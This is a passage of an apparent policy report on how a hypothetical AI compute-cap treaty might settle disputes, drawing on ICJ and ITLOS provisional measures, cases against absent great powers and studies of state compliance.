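India rejected both rulings the same day, saying that the court had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions and that India had never recognised its earlier rulings, according to The Week's *'No jurisdiction'* (2026). India's terms had not changed by 10 October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) reported that the abeyance has given India more freedom to work on the western rivers, although large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

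It is unclear whether India has kept the concrete at Ratle below the set levels. India had stopped sending Lino construction updates by the start of 2026, and some press reports have described the work as speeding up, others as behind schedule.

### Sorting the questions in the sample dispute

In the sample dispute, counting B's training operations looks like a job for an engineer, and defining "training" looks like a job for a judge. In practice each depends on the other. Suppose B's 1,000 chips ran for 35 days at 40% utilisation, which makes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. B spent 70% of these adjusting the model. It spent the other 30% having the model write practice answers, which B graded and used for further training. If the treaty does not specify whether writing practice answers counts as training, two totals are possible:

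| Reading of "training" | Operations that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers count | 1.2 × 10^24 | B broke the cap |
| Practice answers do not count | 8.4 × 10^23 | B stayed within it |

An expert could count perfectly and still not know whether B had broken the treaty. The same problem arose with pondage, where the calculation was easy once somebody had settled the rule.

A treaty with two tracks would also need someone to assign each question to one of them. If each government could choose its own track, both would rush to file, and B would have the advantage because it would know about its run before A did. B could file first by asking an expert a harmless question about the site's record-keeping. Under a clause like Article IX(6), it might then argue that A could not go to court until the expert had finished.

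Letting the expert sort the questions would avoid the race but could be slow. Lino's case took 27 months to get past this stage, long enough for B's 1,000 chips to reach the cap about 28 times. The office that appoints the expert should not sort the questions either, given what happened when the World Bank received two requests.

It would be simpler to have only one case. A would file with the tribunal, and the tribunal's president would send the measuring to an expert. The expert would report how many operations went into each kind of work, without deciding which kinds counted. Meanwhile the tribunal would interpret the treaty, and at the end it would add up the operations that did count. The main questions could be divided like this:

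| Question | Expert | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation? | Decides | Accepts the answer |
| Do practice answers count as training? | Counts them separately | Decides |
| Did B start from an old model? | Compares the two models | Decides how much similarity makes it the same model |
| Does an exception or a security clause apply? | No role | Decides |

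A fixed list of technical points would not be enough, as the third question shows. Whether two models are related is partly a matter of measurement, but the treaty has to determine how close the relation must be to matter.

These clauses would put the arrangement into effect:

- One case: "A party brings any dispute under this treaty to the tribunal. No other body under this treaty may open a separate case about the same facts, and an expert already working on them reports to the tribunal."
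- Sorting: "The president of the tribunal sends questions of measurement to the expert within two days of taking office, and keeps any question that is in doubt. No party may challenge a ruling because of how the president sorted the questions."
- Numbers: "The expert reports the operations used for each kind of work, with a margin of error. The tribunal accepts these figures unless the expert ignored evidence or made an obvious mistake."
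- Meaning: "Only the tribunal interprets this treaty. Its interpretations bind experts in later cases."
- Appointments: "No official may delay an appointment because another case is pending."
- Protection: "The tribunal may order a party to preserve anything that the expert needs to examine, or to stop work that would make the expert's answer useless."

The clause on meaning should make later cases faster, because once the tribunal had ruled on practice answers, two governments with the same disagreement would need only an expert to count the answers.

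B might still prefer an expert working alone. An engineer who reports a number does not accuse a government of breaking the law, and India took its case to an engineer while it was boycotting the court. The treaty could let A and B agree to ask the expert only for the count and settle the rest themselves. The treaty should require both to consent, because B could otherwise use the expert to keep A away from the tribunal.

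A single case would have prevented the long argument that began in 2016, but India probably still would have withdrawn in 2025 from the procedure it had chosen.

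## How quickly can a tribunal order a state to stop?

The court in Pakistan's case took about five months to limit the concrete at Ratle. Other international courts have often made urgent orders, called provisional measures, within three to six weeks, and one did so within a day. Judges make these orders before the final decision so that neither side can destroy what the case is about. In the sample dispute, even three weeks could be far too long, because 20,000 chips can reach the cap in about 35 hours.

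### The five tests

A state that asks the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for provisional measures normally has to pass five tests, and Ukraine passed them all in March 2022. Russia had justified its invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Ukraine denied this and sued two days after the invasion began, relying on the Genocide Convention, which gives the court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. The ICJ's order, *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2022), goes through the tests in turn.

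The court must appear to have jurisdiction, though the judges need not be certain yet. Russia stayed away from the hearing but sent a letter denying that the court had jurisdiction. It had also said it was acting in self-defence under the UN Charter. The judges replied that the same events can cause disputes under more than one treaty, and that officials on both sides had clearly been arguing about genocide.

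The right that the claimant wants to protect must be plausible. Ukraine claimed a right not to be invaded on the pretext of stopping a genocide. The judges found this plausible because they had seen no evidence of a genocide and doubted that the convention allowed a state to use force in another country to prevent one. The order must also be linked to that right. Suspending the invasion would protect Ukraine's right not to be invaded.

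The harm must be irreparable, meaning that a final judgment could not make up for it. Deaths clearly qualify. Finally, the matter must be urgent: there must be a real and imminent risk that the harm will occur before the court's final decision.

The judges voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, according to the ICJ's *The Court indicates provisional measures* (2022). Russia continued the war. In February 2024 the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend operations probably lapsed then. The early tests are lenient enough that a state can be under an order for nearly two years before the court decides it has no jurisdiction.

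Lawyers disagree most about plausibility. Sometimes the ICJ has asked only whether the treaty could support the claimant's reading. In most recent cases it has also looked for some evidence of a violation (Saengkrai and Yüksel, *The LaGrand effect*, 2026). Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, wants the court to apply the stricter version consistently, and also criticises it for discussing only one or two of the tests when it refused three recent requests. That criticism seems weaker, because a request that fails one test fails altogether.

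### Are these orders binding?

For decades it was unclear whether states had to obey the ICJ's provisional measures. The English text of Article 41 of the court's Statute lets it "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text is closer to "must".

The court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. A treaty required American officials to tell the brothers that they could ask the German consulate for help, but the officials had not done so. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on the evening of 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date. The next day, without a hearing, the judges told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until they had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

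In June 2001 the court held that its provisional measures are binding, because it could not do its work if a state were free to destroy the subject of a case. It also found that the United States had violated its order in this case. American officials had passed the order to Arizona's governor without even asking for a delay.

A state that disobeys an interim order still faces little penalty. In two cases, the ICJ only declared that there had been a breach. In 2015 it found that Nicaragua had violated an order in a border dispute, but refused to make it pay for the extra hearing that Costa Rica had needed. In 2024 it found that Russia had disobeyed a 2017 order about a ban on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. The court found this breach even though Ukraine had not proved that the ban itself was discriminatory, so a state can be held in breach of an order even if it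 wins on the underlying claim.

### Before the arbitrators arrive

Arbitration has an extra problem with urgent requests because there is usually no tribunal when a case begins. Under Article 290(5) of UNCLOS, the parties have two weeks to agree on a court that can make an interim order. If they do not agree, the claimant can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), whose 21 judges are already in office. To make an order, ITLOS must find that the future arbitrators would appear to have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for them. The arbitrators can later change or cancel the order. UNCLOS expressly requires the parties to comply promptly with interim orders, which avoids the argument over Article 41.

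Ukraine used this procedure to seek the release of the ships and sailors that Russia had seized near the Kerch Strait. It gave notice of arbitration on 1 April 2019, waited two weeks and applied to ITLOS on 16 April. Russia sent written arguments but did not attend the hearing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *International Tribunal For The Law Of The Sea Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2019), the judges thought that seizing a warship could seriously harm a state's dignity and sovereignty. They also had humanitarian concerns about the imprisoned sailors.

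On 25 May ITLOS ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 1, to release the ships and the men immediately, but it did not order Russia to drop the prosecutions. The CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, records that ITLOS also told both governments to report by 25 June. The order came 44 days before the arbitral tribunal was complete, but six months after the seizure.

Article 290 also allows orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, even if neither party's own rights are at risk. An AI treaty could have a similar rule for public safety, so that A would not have to show that B's model threatened A in particular.

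### From request to order

| Case | Court | Request | Order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand (Germany v. United States) | ICJ | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 |
| Invasion of Ukraine (Ukraine v. Russia) | ICJ | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| MOX Plant (Ireland v. United Kingdom) | ITLOS | 9 November 2001 | 3 December 2001 | 24 |
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (Australia and New Zealand v. Japan) | ITLOS | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 |
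| Gaza (South Africa v. Israel) | ICJ | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| Land Reclamation (Malaysia v. Singapore) | ITLOS | 5 September 2003 | 8 October 2003 | 33 |
| Naval vessels (Ukraine v. Russia) | ITLOS | 16 April 2019 | 25 May 2019 | 39 |

The ITLOS figures don't include the two-week wait before a claimant can apply. In the naval vessels case, the order came 54 days after Ukraine's notice of arbitration.

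Most of the time is spent arranging a hearing and then writing the order. In 2022 the ICJ held its hearing nine days after Ukraine filed its case and issued its order nine days later. Before the court rules, its president can send a letter asking a state not to undermine a later order. Ukraine asked for a letter telling Russia to halt all military action. The president wrote within three days, but only reminded Russia to act in a way that would let any order have its proper effect.

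The WTO has no equivalent of provisional measures, so a panel cannot suspend a tariff or a ban while it considers a case. The American duties on Spanish olives stayed in force for the 29 months that the panel took. Mexico proposed letting panels order preventive measures in 2002, but the other members did not adopt the idea. Going without such orders is easier to accept in trade, where the harm is mostly financial, although the WTO does not refund those losses.

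### Three orders that left room to continue

In the tuna case, Japan had started an experimental fishing programme on top of its last agreed quota, saying that the extra catch would help to show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought that the programme endangered the fish. UNCLOS Debate's *UNCLOS ITLOS tribunal has applied precautionary principle before in Southern Bluefin Tuna* quotes the judges as saying that they "cannot conclusively assess the scientific evidence". Everyone agreed, however, that the stock was severely depleted, and the judges told the parties to proceed with "prudence and caution", according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures*. They ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas. Japan could continue its experiments only if the others agreed or the catch counted against its quota.

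Critics of UNCLOS fear that this precautionary approach will harm trade and innovation. But the order was fairly modest, because it held the three governments to limits they had once accepted. A more serious objection is that it was in force for about eleven months before the arbitrators declined to hear the case and revoked the order.

In 2003, Malaysia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to make Singapore suspend work extending its coastline into the narrow waters between the two countries, citing damage to currents, wildlife and fishing. The tribunal did not order a halt. It unanimously told the two governments to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year. In the meantime, Singapore could not build in ways that might cause irreparable harm to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the sea.

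Each government chose two experts, who produced a joint report in November 2004. Tommy Koh, who represented Singapore, later wrote that most of the effects they found were too small to detect outside a computer model, and that changes to the works could deal with the rest. In April 2005 the governments signed a settlement, which the arbitrators only had to record. Under it, Singapore altered part of its planned shoreline and compensated Malaysian fishermen. Both sides trusted the study because they had commissioned it together, and Singapore could wait because most of its project went ahead.

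In the MOX Plant case, Ireland wanted Britain to suspend a factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. The judges did not think the matter was urgent enough to stop the plant before the arbitrators took over. They ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks, monitor them and work out ways to prevent pollution. The plant began handling plutonium later the same month. An order like this helps a claimant that needs information, but it lets the activity continue.

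### How often states comply

The usual estimate is that states have complied with about 50% of the ICJ's provisional measures since 2001. Beamguard takes this figure from a 2023 article by the lawyer Matei Alexianu and adds that the rate is falling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) gives a similar figure for "substantive compliance", meaning that the state did what the order required. Neither source lists the orders it counted or explains how to count a state that obeys late or in part, so the figure is only a rough guide. A recount should be possible, because Vosloo's *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024) assembled a dataset covering 1947 to 2023.

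The definition of compliance matters a great deal. ITLOS ordered Russia to release the Ukrainian sailors immediately, but Russia sent them home 105 days later, in a prisoner exchange on 7 September 2019, and returned the ships in November. A researcher could record that as compliance, late compliance or a bargain that had little to do with the order. Other cases are clearer, such as the ICJ's February 2023 order that Azerbaijan end its blockade of Nagorno-Karabakh, where 120,000 ethnic Armenians lived. *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023) reports that nothing had changed 43 days later.

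States comply much more often with orders to file a report, at a rate Völkerrechtsblog puts at 100%. Myanmar, which Gambia had accused of genocide, filed twelve reports totalling almost 1,600 pages. Since February 2026 the ICJ's rules have required it to publish such reports as soon as possible, unless the court upholds a party's objection. Publicity may push some governments to comply, but *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) warns that others may use the reports to promote their own version of events, or stop reporting to protect sensitive information.

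Saengkrai and Yüksel studied which provisional measures states request from the ICJ and which ones the court grants, but not whether respondents comply. Their dataset covers 164 cases from 1947 to 2024, 60 of which included a request. States asked for 252 separate measures. The court granted 38 in full and 67 in part, refused 135 and made no decision on 12. After the 2001 LaGrand judgment, states asked for more and the court became more cautious, especially in cases without fighting or an immediate threat to life. Saengkrai and Yüksel do not claim that the judgment caused the change.

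An order can have effects even if the respondent ignores it. In *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, Alexianu (2024) expected the Gaza order to help campaigners who were suing the Dutch government over aircraft parts for Israel. In an AI case, an order against B could give chip-exporting countries a reason to stop supplying it.

### Could A get an order in the sample dispute?

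A would probably pass most of the tests. The treaty caps training, so A plausibly has a right to B's compliance, though it should bring some evidence, such as records of chip purchases. An order to stop the run would have an obvious link to that right. B would object that the site was military, and under a self-judging security clause, that objection might defeat the request at the first test.

B's best argument would be that no harm is irreparable, because it could delete the model if it lost. A would reply that B could copy the model in the meantime, and nobody could confirm that every copy had been deleted. The tuna order would help A. The judges could hold B to the agreed cap without deciding how dangerous the model was, and they could count the run against the cap even if B called it safety research. But the ICJ's caution in cases without fighting or an immediate threat to life suggests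 that A could still lose.

Even if a request succeeds, the order might come too late. Suppose A applied when the run began. With 1,000 chips, B would have used 62% of the cap after 18 days, the time the ICJ took in 2022, and 96% after the 28 days of the tuna case. If the order took as long as the one on land reclamation, B would pass the cap before it was issued. With 20,000 chips, B would have used 68% of the cap after one day, so only an order as fast as the one in LaGrand would arrive in time.

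Even in a late order, the tribunal could still bar B from using, copying or further training the model until the final ruling, provided the treaty also banned keeping it. A joint study like the one in Singapore would suit a slower dispute, such as one over how to count operations, but not one over a training run already under way.

### A judge on duty

The European Court of Human Rights uses a rota of judges who can decide urgent requests without a hearing, for example to stop a deportation. An AI treaty could copy this. If A took a day to notice the 20,000 chips and the duty judge took six hours, B would be at about 86% of the cap when the order arrived. B would then have about five hours to obey before reaching the cap. The order could expire after ten days unless the full tribunal renewed it, which would limit the damage from a mistake.

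State A might wait to file until a sympathetic judge was on duty. Keeping three judges on call and drawing one by lot after each complaint would make that harder. State B might claim that it never received the order, so the treaty should require every party to staff a contact point day and night, and it should treat delivery there as notice.

The duty judge would also need a clear test for granting requests. The European court granted 1,419 requests and refused 359 in 2023, when it tightened its test. In 2024 it granted 371 and refused 347, according to figures that Beamguard cites. A lenient test would tempt governments to use the judge against lawful projects. But if the test were strict, A's request might fail because A would have the least evidence in the first hours.

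### An automatic freeze

A treaty could save those six hours by making B pause as soon as a complaint met a fixed standard. For example, the technical body might have to confirm both unregistered chips and unexplained electricity use. The pause would not ruin B's work, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one. The pause would have to cover the model as well as the building, or B could move a saved copy to another site and continue training.

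A could easily abuse the power to demand a freeze. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips would cost B $960,000 a day, and the lost time could matter more than the money. If A could demand 20 freezes a year, the draft treaty's limit for challenge inspections, and each lasted five days, B could lose 100 days a year. A state that was behind in AI would have a strong incentive to do this. Germany feared in 1899 that its rivals would use arbitration to delay it in a similar way.

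The ICJ has never penalised a state for a failed request, so the treaty would have to provide its own deterrent against frivolous complaints. It could require the complaining state to pay for the lost time if the complaint proved groundless, or to pause an equal number of its own chips during the freeze. The second rule would discourage frivolous complaints between two large AI powers, but a state without a large cluster could never complain.

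### Preserving the logs

An order to preserve evidence is much easier to justify, because B loses almost nothing by keeping its records. The ICJ ordered Israel to preserve evidence in the Gaza case, and in 1996 it gave a similar order to both Cameroon and Nigeria in their border dispute. The AI treaty could make this duty automatic as soon as a complaint is filed. B would have a few hours to send the registry digital fingerprints of its logs, and would then file daily meter readings from the site. States have a good record of filing reports, so B might do this even if it refused to stop.

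Power meter readings would also help verify a freeze. Twenty thousand H100 chips can draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a real pause should show up as a drop in the readings, provided that inspectors had sealed the meter beforehand.

B could still preserve false logs, or claim that an accident had destroyed the real ones, though the default utilisation figure would then apply. A could also misuse the order by naming dozens of sites to try to learn from B's replies which ones mattered. The registry should therefore withhold the fingerprints and readings from A until the tribunal decides that the complaint deserves a hearing.

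## What happens when a powerful state stays away or defies the ruling?

If ordered to stop, B could leave the proceedings, but the case would continue and the ruling would still bind B. The United States, Russia and China have each lost a case they refused to attend, and none accepted the ruling at the time. Russia later agreed to pay half of the compensation it owed. The United States paid nothing, because Nicaragua eventually dropped its claim. China has rejected the ruling against it for ten years.

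### Deciding a case with one side missing

Article 9 of Annex VII to UNCLOS has nearly the same rule as Article 53 of the ICJ's Statute. If a state stays away, the case goes on, but the judges must still satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

The International Court of Justice explained in 1986 what judges must do when a state stays away. They must be as certain about the law as in any other case, but the state's absence matters less there because judges are expected to know the law themselves. The facts are harder to establish because the judges' own enquiries cannot fully make up for the missing party. They need convincing evidence as far as the case allows, though they do not have to check every detail. The absent state also gives up its chance to answer the other side's allegations.

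Governments that stay away from a case usually still send letters, publish papers and make speeches about it, and judges have to decide whether to take these into account. The court said in the same judgment that it wanted to know both governments' views, but that a state must not profit from its absence. When senior American officials had publicly acknowledged facts that hurt their own side, the court treated the statements as a kind of admission. The judges also used a State Department booklet about Nicaragua that nobody had formally submitted.

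The arbitrators in the South China Sea case treated a paper China published as an objection to their jurisdiction. According to ASIL, they also considered possible objections that China had not raised and asked the Philippines for more written argument. They hired their own experts on coral reefs and navigation.

All this is a poor substitute for an opponent who takes part. Cembrano-Mallari (2025), in *Non-Appearance and Compliance in the Context of the UN Convention*, calls the disadvantages of proceedings without one grave and asks why states start them when they expect the other side to stay away. A government may want a ruling mainly to show to other governments or to use in later negotiations.

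### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In early 1984 people working for the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April the United States tried to remove Central American disputes from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, and Nicaragua sued three days later. But the United States had promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance, and the judges held it to the promise.

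The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction and lost in November 1984. It withdrew from the case in January 1985, and in October it gave notice that it would end its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Neither step stopped the case, because jurisdiction is determined as of the date a case is filed. The judges added that a state that appears before the court to contest jurisdiction accepts that it may lose on that point.

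The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels were allegedly getting weapons from Nicaragua. On 27 June 1986, the judges rejected this justification by 12 votes to 3, because sending weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack. They found that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it owed compensation.

The court rejected parts of Nicaragua's case. It refused to hold the United States responsible for the Contras' own abuses, since the evidence did not show that American officials had controlled those operations. It also refused to order an immediate payment of $370.2 million. But staying away probably hurt the United States when the court decided the facts. The American absence left only the judges to question Nicaragua's witnesses, and the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, argued in a dissent that Nicaragua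 had misled the court about its weapons supplies.

Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in new aid to the Contras, and the aid became law that October. Nicaragua twice asked the Security Council to call for compliance. Each time 11 of the 15 members voted in favour and the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 for a non-binding resolution calling for compliance.

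Washington later changed its policy. Congress cut off military aid to the Contras in 1988, and the trade embargo ended in 1990. Nguyen (2016) partly credits flexible diplomacy after the verdict, but other causes look stronger. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that helped pay for the war, had damaged support for the Contras in Congress. The embargo ended only after Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out.

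The new president, Violeta Chamorro, needed American aid, and in September 1991 her government dropped the compensation claim. The claim presumably had some bargaining value in talks about that aid, but the court never decided how much compensation was due.

### Arctic Sunrise

On 18 September 2013 Greenpeace activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a ship registered in the Netherlands, tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. The next day Russian officers boarded the ship from a helicopter and seized it. Russia detained all 30 people on board and charged them with piracy, a charge it later reduced to hooliganism.

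The Netherlands began an Annex VII arbitration in October. Russia refused to take part, citing its exclusion for law enforcement, but the arbitrators later found that the exclusion did not cover the case.

In November ITLOS ordered Russia to release the ship and the crew once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million. Russia ignored the order, but its own courts were already granting the crew bail. The crew went home in December after an amnesty, while Russia kept the ship for 11 months, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). The Sochi Winter Olympics opened in February 2014, and the timing suggests that Russia cared at least as much about its image before the Games as about the order.

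In August 2015 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Netherlands. They found that the boarding could not be justified as a response to piracy, because piracy requires an attack on another ship and a fixed platform is not a ship, and that Russia had no other valid reason to board without Dutch permission. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they also found that Russia had committed two further breaches during the case by ignoring the ITLOS order and not paying its share of the tribunal's costs. In July 2017 they set compensation at about €5.4 million plus interest, including €1.7 million for damage to the ship, €600,000 for the distress of the 30 people, and €625,000 to repay the Netherlands for covering Russia's share of the costs.

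Russia rejected the rulings. As late as April 2018, its foreign ministry complained that the arbitration was overshadowing relations with the Netherlands, according to UiT's *Settlement of the dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (2019). On 17 May 2019, the two governments announced a full and final settlement. Russia was expected to pay €2.7 million under it, Rappler reported.

Russia therefore settled by paying half the award, 22 months after the arbitrators set the amount. It probably would have paid nothing without the award, since it had already released the ship and the crew. The sum was tiny for a state of its size, and paying it required no change in policy.

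### The South China Sea arbitration

China claims most of the South China Sea and marks the claim on its maps with a line of nine dashes. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* recounts how China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 200 kilometres from the Philippines, in 2012. The Philippines started an Annex VII arbitration in January 2013. China refused to take part or to name an arbitrator, so the President of ITLOS appointed one in its place.

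In a position paper published in December 2014, China argued that the case was really about who owned the islands, which UNCLOS does not regulate. It also argued that the two countries had agreed to negotiate, and that in 2006 it had excluded disputes about sea boundaries from compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators answered that they could decide what waters a rock entitles its owner to without deciding who the owner is or where a boundary runs. They also found that the promise to negotiate was political and did not rule out arbitration.

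The award of 12 July 2016 was unanimous. Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) contains these main findings:

- China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the line beyond what UNCLOS gives it.
- None of the Spratly Islands generates a 200-mile zone.
- China violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration, and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef.
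- China unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing in their traditional grounds at Scarborough Shoal.
- China's island-building caused severe harm to coral reefs.

China's public statements helped it on one point. The arbitrators asked for its environmental studies of the island-building and received none. But Chinese officials and scientists had repeatedly said that thorough studies existed, so the arbitrators declined to find that China had done none. On this point, they ruled against China only for failing to share the studies. Other arbitrators later ruled the same way on Russia's studies of the Kerch bridge.

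China called the award null and void. The Philippines, under its new president, Rodrigo Duterte, also played it down. Phan and Nguyen (2017), in *The South China Sea Arbitration*, note that Manila at first called the award a milestone and later dismissed it as a piece of paper. China's conduct at sea has varied since then:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Duterte visits Beijing, and China lets Filipinos fish around Scarborough Shoal again |
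| September 2023 | China puts a 300-metre floating barrier near the shoal, and the Philippine coast guard cuts it |
| June 2024 | Chinese coast guards block Philippine navy boats carrying supplies to Second Thomas Shoal |
| July 2024 | The two governments make a provisional arrangement for those supplies |
| November 2024 | China formally draws territorial sea baselines around Scarborough Shoal |
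| August 2025 | Two Chinese vessels collide near the shoal while chasing a Philippine coast guard ship |
| September 2025 | China announces a nature reserve at the shoal |

China has not moved closer to accepting the award. On the award's tenth anniversary in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*). According to Liu (2026), in *Philippine side hypes up South China Sea arbitration again*, the embassy argues that the arbitrators abused the UNCLOS procedure and got both the facts and the law wrong. China could have made these arguments to the tribunal.

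The award has mattered more to other governments. In 2020 Indonesia cited it in a note to the United Nations rejecting China's line, and the United States aligned its legal position with the award. Thirteen allies of the Philippines rejected China's claims at its anniversary, according to *13 Phl allies reject China’s sea claims* (Oliquino, 2026). Two weeks later, Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., promised to keep upholding the award, according to a report in Chinese state media, *Chinese expert slams Marcos’ speech defending illegal ‘SCS arbitration’ as political grandstanding* (Zhang, 2026).

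This support has not given the Philippines control of the waters it won. In 2022 its government suspended gas exploration at Reed Bank, which the arbitrators had treated as part of the Philippine continental shelf.

### Do great powers ignore rulings?

Sceptics conclude from these cases that a great power obeys a tribunal only when it gives up little by doing so. After the rulings, the United States kept funding a war and China kept its artificial islands. In *Nicaragua*, the United States could also veto enforcement in the Security Council. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) found that the Council has never acted to enforce an ICJ judgment. Sceptics also argue that if tribunals regularly rule against the wishes of strong states, those states will ignore the rulings and stop using the tribunals.

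The other side thinks this sets the bar too high. Phan (2019) found that states had complied with an overwhelming majority of decisions under UNCLOS, and that permanent members of the Security Council had complied even after losing cases they never agreed to. A ruling can also change what a state asks for in negotiations, or which governments support it. Helfer and Slaughter, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, accused leading sceptics of errors in method and evidence.

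The sceptics are closer to the truth about the most important disputes. Nguyen points out that China stood to lose a huge area of resource-rich sea, while the *Nicaragua* and *Arctic Sunrise* rulings did much less damage to American and Russian prestige. None of the three governments gave up anything it valued highly because a tribunal told it to. But rulings against great powers have had some effect. The Netherlands got money, and the Philippines got diplomatic support that an accusation alone would probably not have brought.

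### What the compliance studies count

Researchers have tried to measure compliance more systematically, and they get very different numbers:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulson, cited by Garay and colleagues | ICJ decisions, 1946–1987 | Full compliance with 80% |
| Paulson, cited by Garay and colleagues | ICJ decisions, 1987–2004 | Full compliance with 60% |
| Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* | 29 rulings of the ICJ and its predecessor, up to May 2007 | Both sides complied with 28 |
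| Webb | 20 final ICJ judgments over about a decade | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 with no obligation |
| Webb | 15 final rulings under UNCLOS | Compliance with 14 |

Webb's categories for the ICJ cover only 18 of the 20 judgments. Five of those 18 required nothing. States complied fully with 5 of the other 13 and at least partly with 9.

Much of the disagreement comes from how compliance is defined. Paulson counts a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and reasonably carried out its obligations in good faith. Mitchell and Hensel count compliance when both sides accepted and implemented the decision, which usually meant that the underlying claim ended. They therefore count Iceland as having complied with two 1974 judgments about fishing limits. Constanze Schulte's 2004 study, as quoted by Garay and colleagues, lists the same dispute among the few cases of open defiance.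 Iceland had refused to appear and kept its limits, and its dispute with Britain ended in 1976 largely on Iceland's terms.

Whether a state is counted as complying also depends on when a researcher checks. Nigeria at first refused to leave the Bakassi Peninsula after losing it to Cameroon in 2002, then withdrew its troops four years later after UN mediation. A study finished in 2003 would have recorded a failure. Webb counts the *Arctic Sunrise* case as compliance, so the 14 successes under UNCLOS include one in which the government paid half of what it owed and never accepted the ruling.

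The choice of cases matters even more. Mitchell and Hensel leave out *Nicaragua* because it was not about territory, a river or a maritime claim. *Why Comply?* (Jones 2014) found no direct and deliberate defiance of the ICJ, but its sample starts after *Nicaragua*. Many of the remaining cases are border disputes that two governments jointly took to court because both wanted an answer. Paulson found that willingness to appear was directly related to compliance, so the averages are a poor guide to what an absent state will do.

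Missing information can also distort compliance rates. A.M. Stuyt's survey of arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 covers 467 cases but records whether the states complied for only 220 of them. They complied in 206 of those, or 94%. If states failed to comply in every case without information, the rate would be 44%. The true rate is probably much closer to 94%, but nobody can be sure.

Because states choose which disputes go to a tribunal, its compliance record can understate its influence as well as overstate it. Squatrito's *International Judicial Performance and the Law of the Sea* summarises an argument by Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Andrew Owsiak that states settle maritime disputes privately once they can predict how a court would rule. Compliance statistics leave out those settlements. States could not predict an AI tribunal's decisions from earlier rulings at first, so this effect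 would take years to develop.

### A ruling against an absent B

If B stayed away in the sample dispute and the tribunal ordered it to delete the model, B probably would not comply. Deleting the model would mean giving up a strategic capability, so B's position would be much closer to China's in 2016 than to Russia's in the *Arctic Sunrise* case.

The tribunal would also have trouble proving the breach. If B's defence minister had boasted of training a model well above the cap, the arbitrators could treat that as an admission, but politicians exaggerate, and an admission that a model is very large does not establish when B trained it or how many operations it used. B might also repeat that its engineers had kept careful records showing that the run was lawful. The South China Sea arbitrators gave some weight to similar claims without seeing the documents. An AI treaty should therefore provide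 that an absent party's unsupported statements cannot count in its favour, and that the default utilisation figure applies.

B's suppliers might react more than B. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as Nvidia, which designs them; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them; and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds machines TSMC needs. A government that wanted to stop sales to B could point to the ruling when its own companies complained. Without a ruling, it would have to rely on an accusation from B's rival. The ruling would add little if those governments had already stopped the sales.

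Other parties would want to know whether they could act, since B's breach might not have harmed them directly. Lawyers disagree about when a state may take countermeasures on another state's behalf. Garay and colleagues argue that the duty to obey an ICJ ruling is owed to every state, so any state may help to enforce it. That is an ambitious reading of the law, and their article discusses the objection that it would favour powerful states. An AI treaty could avoid this disagreement by stating that the cap is owed to all parties and listing what each may do after a ruling.

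A ruling could also make an attack more likely. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows A to bomb a data centre as a last resort, and a tribunal's finding would make the bombing easier to defend. B would have a strong reason to turn up and contest the facts. If B still stayed away, A might be acting on evidence that nobody had properly challenged. The treaty should say that a ruling on the number of operations does not by itself authorise force.

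### Penalties written into the treaty

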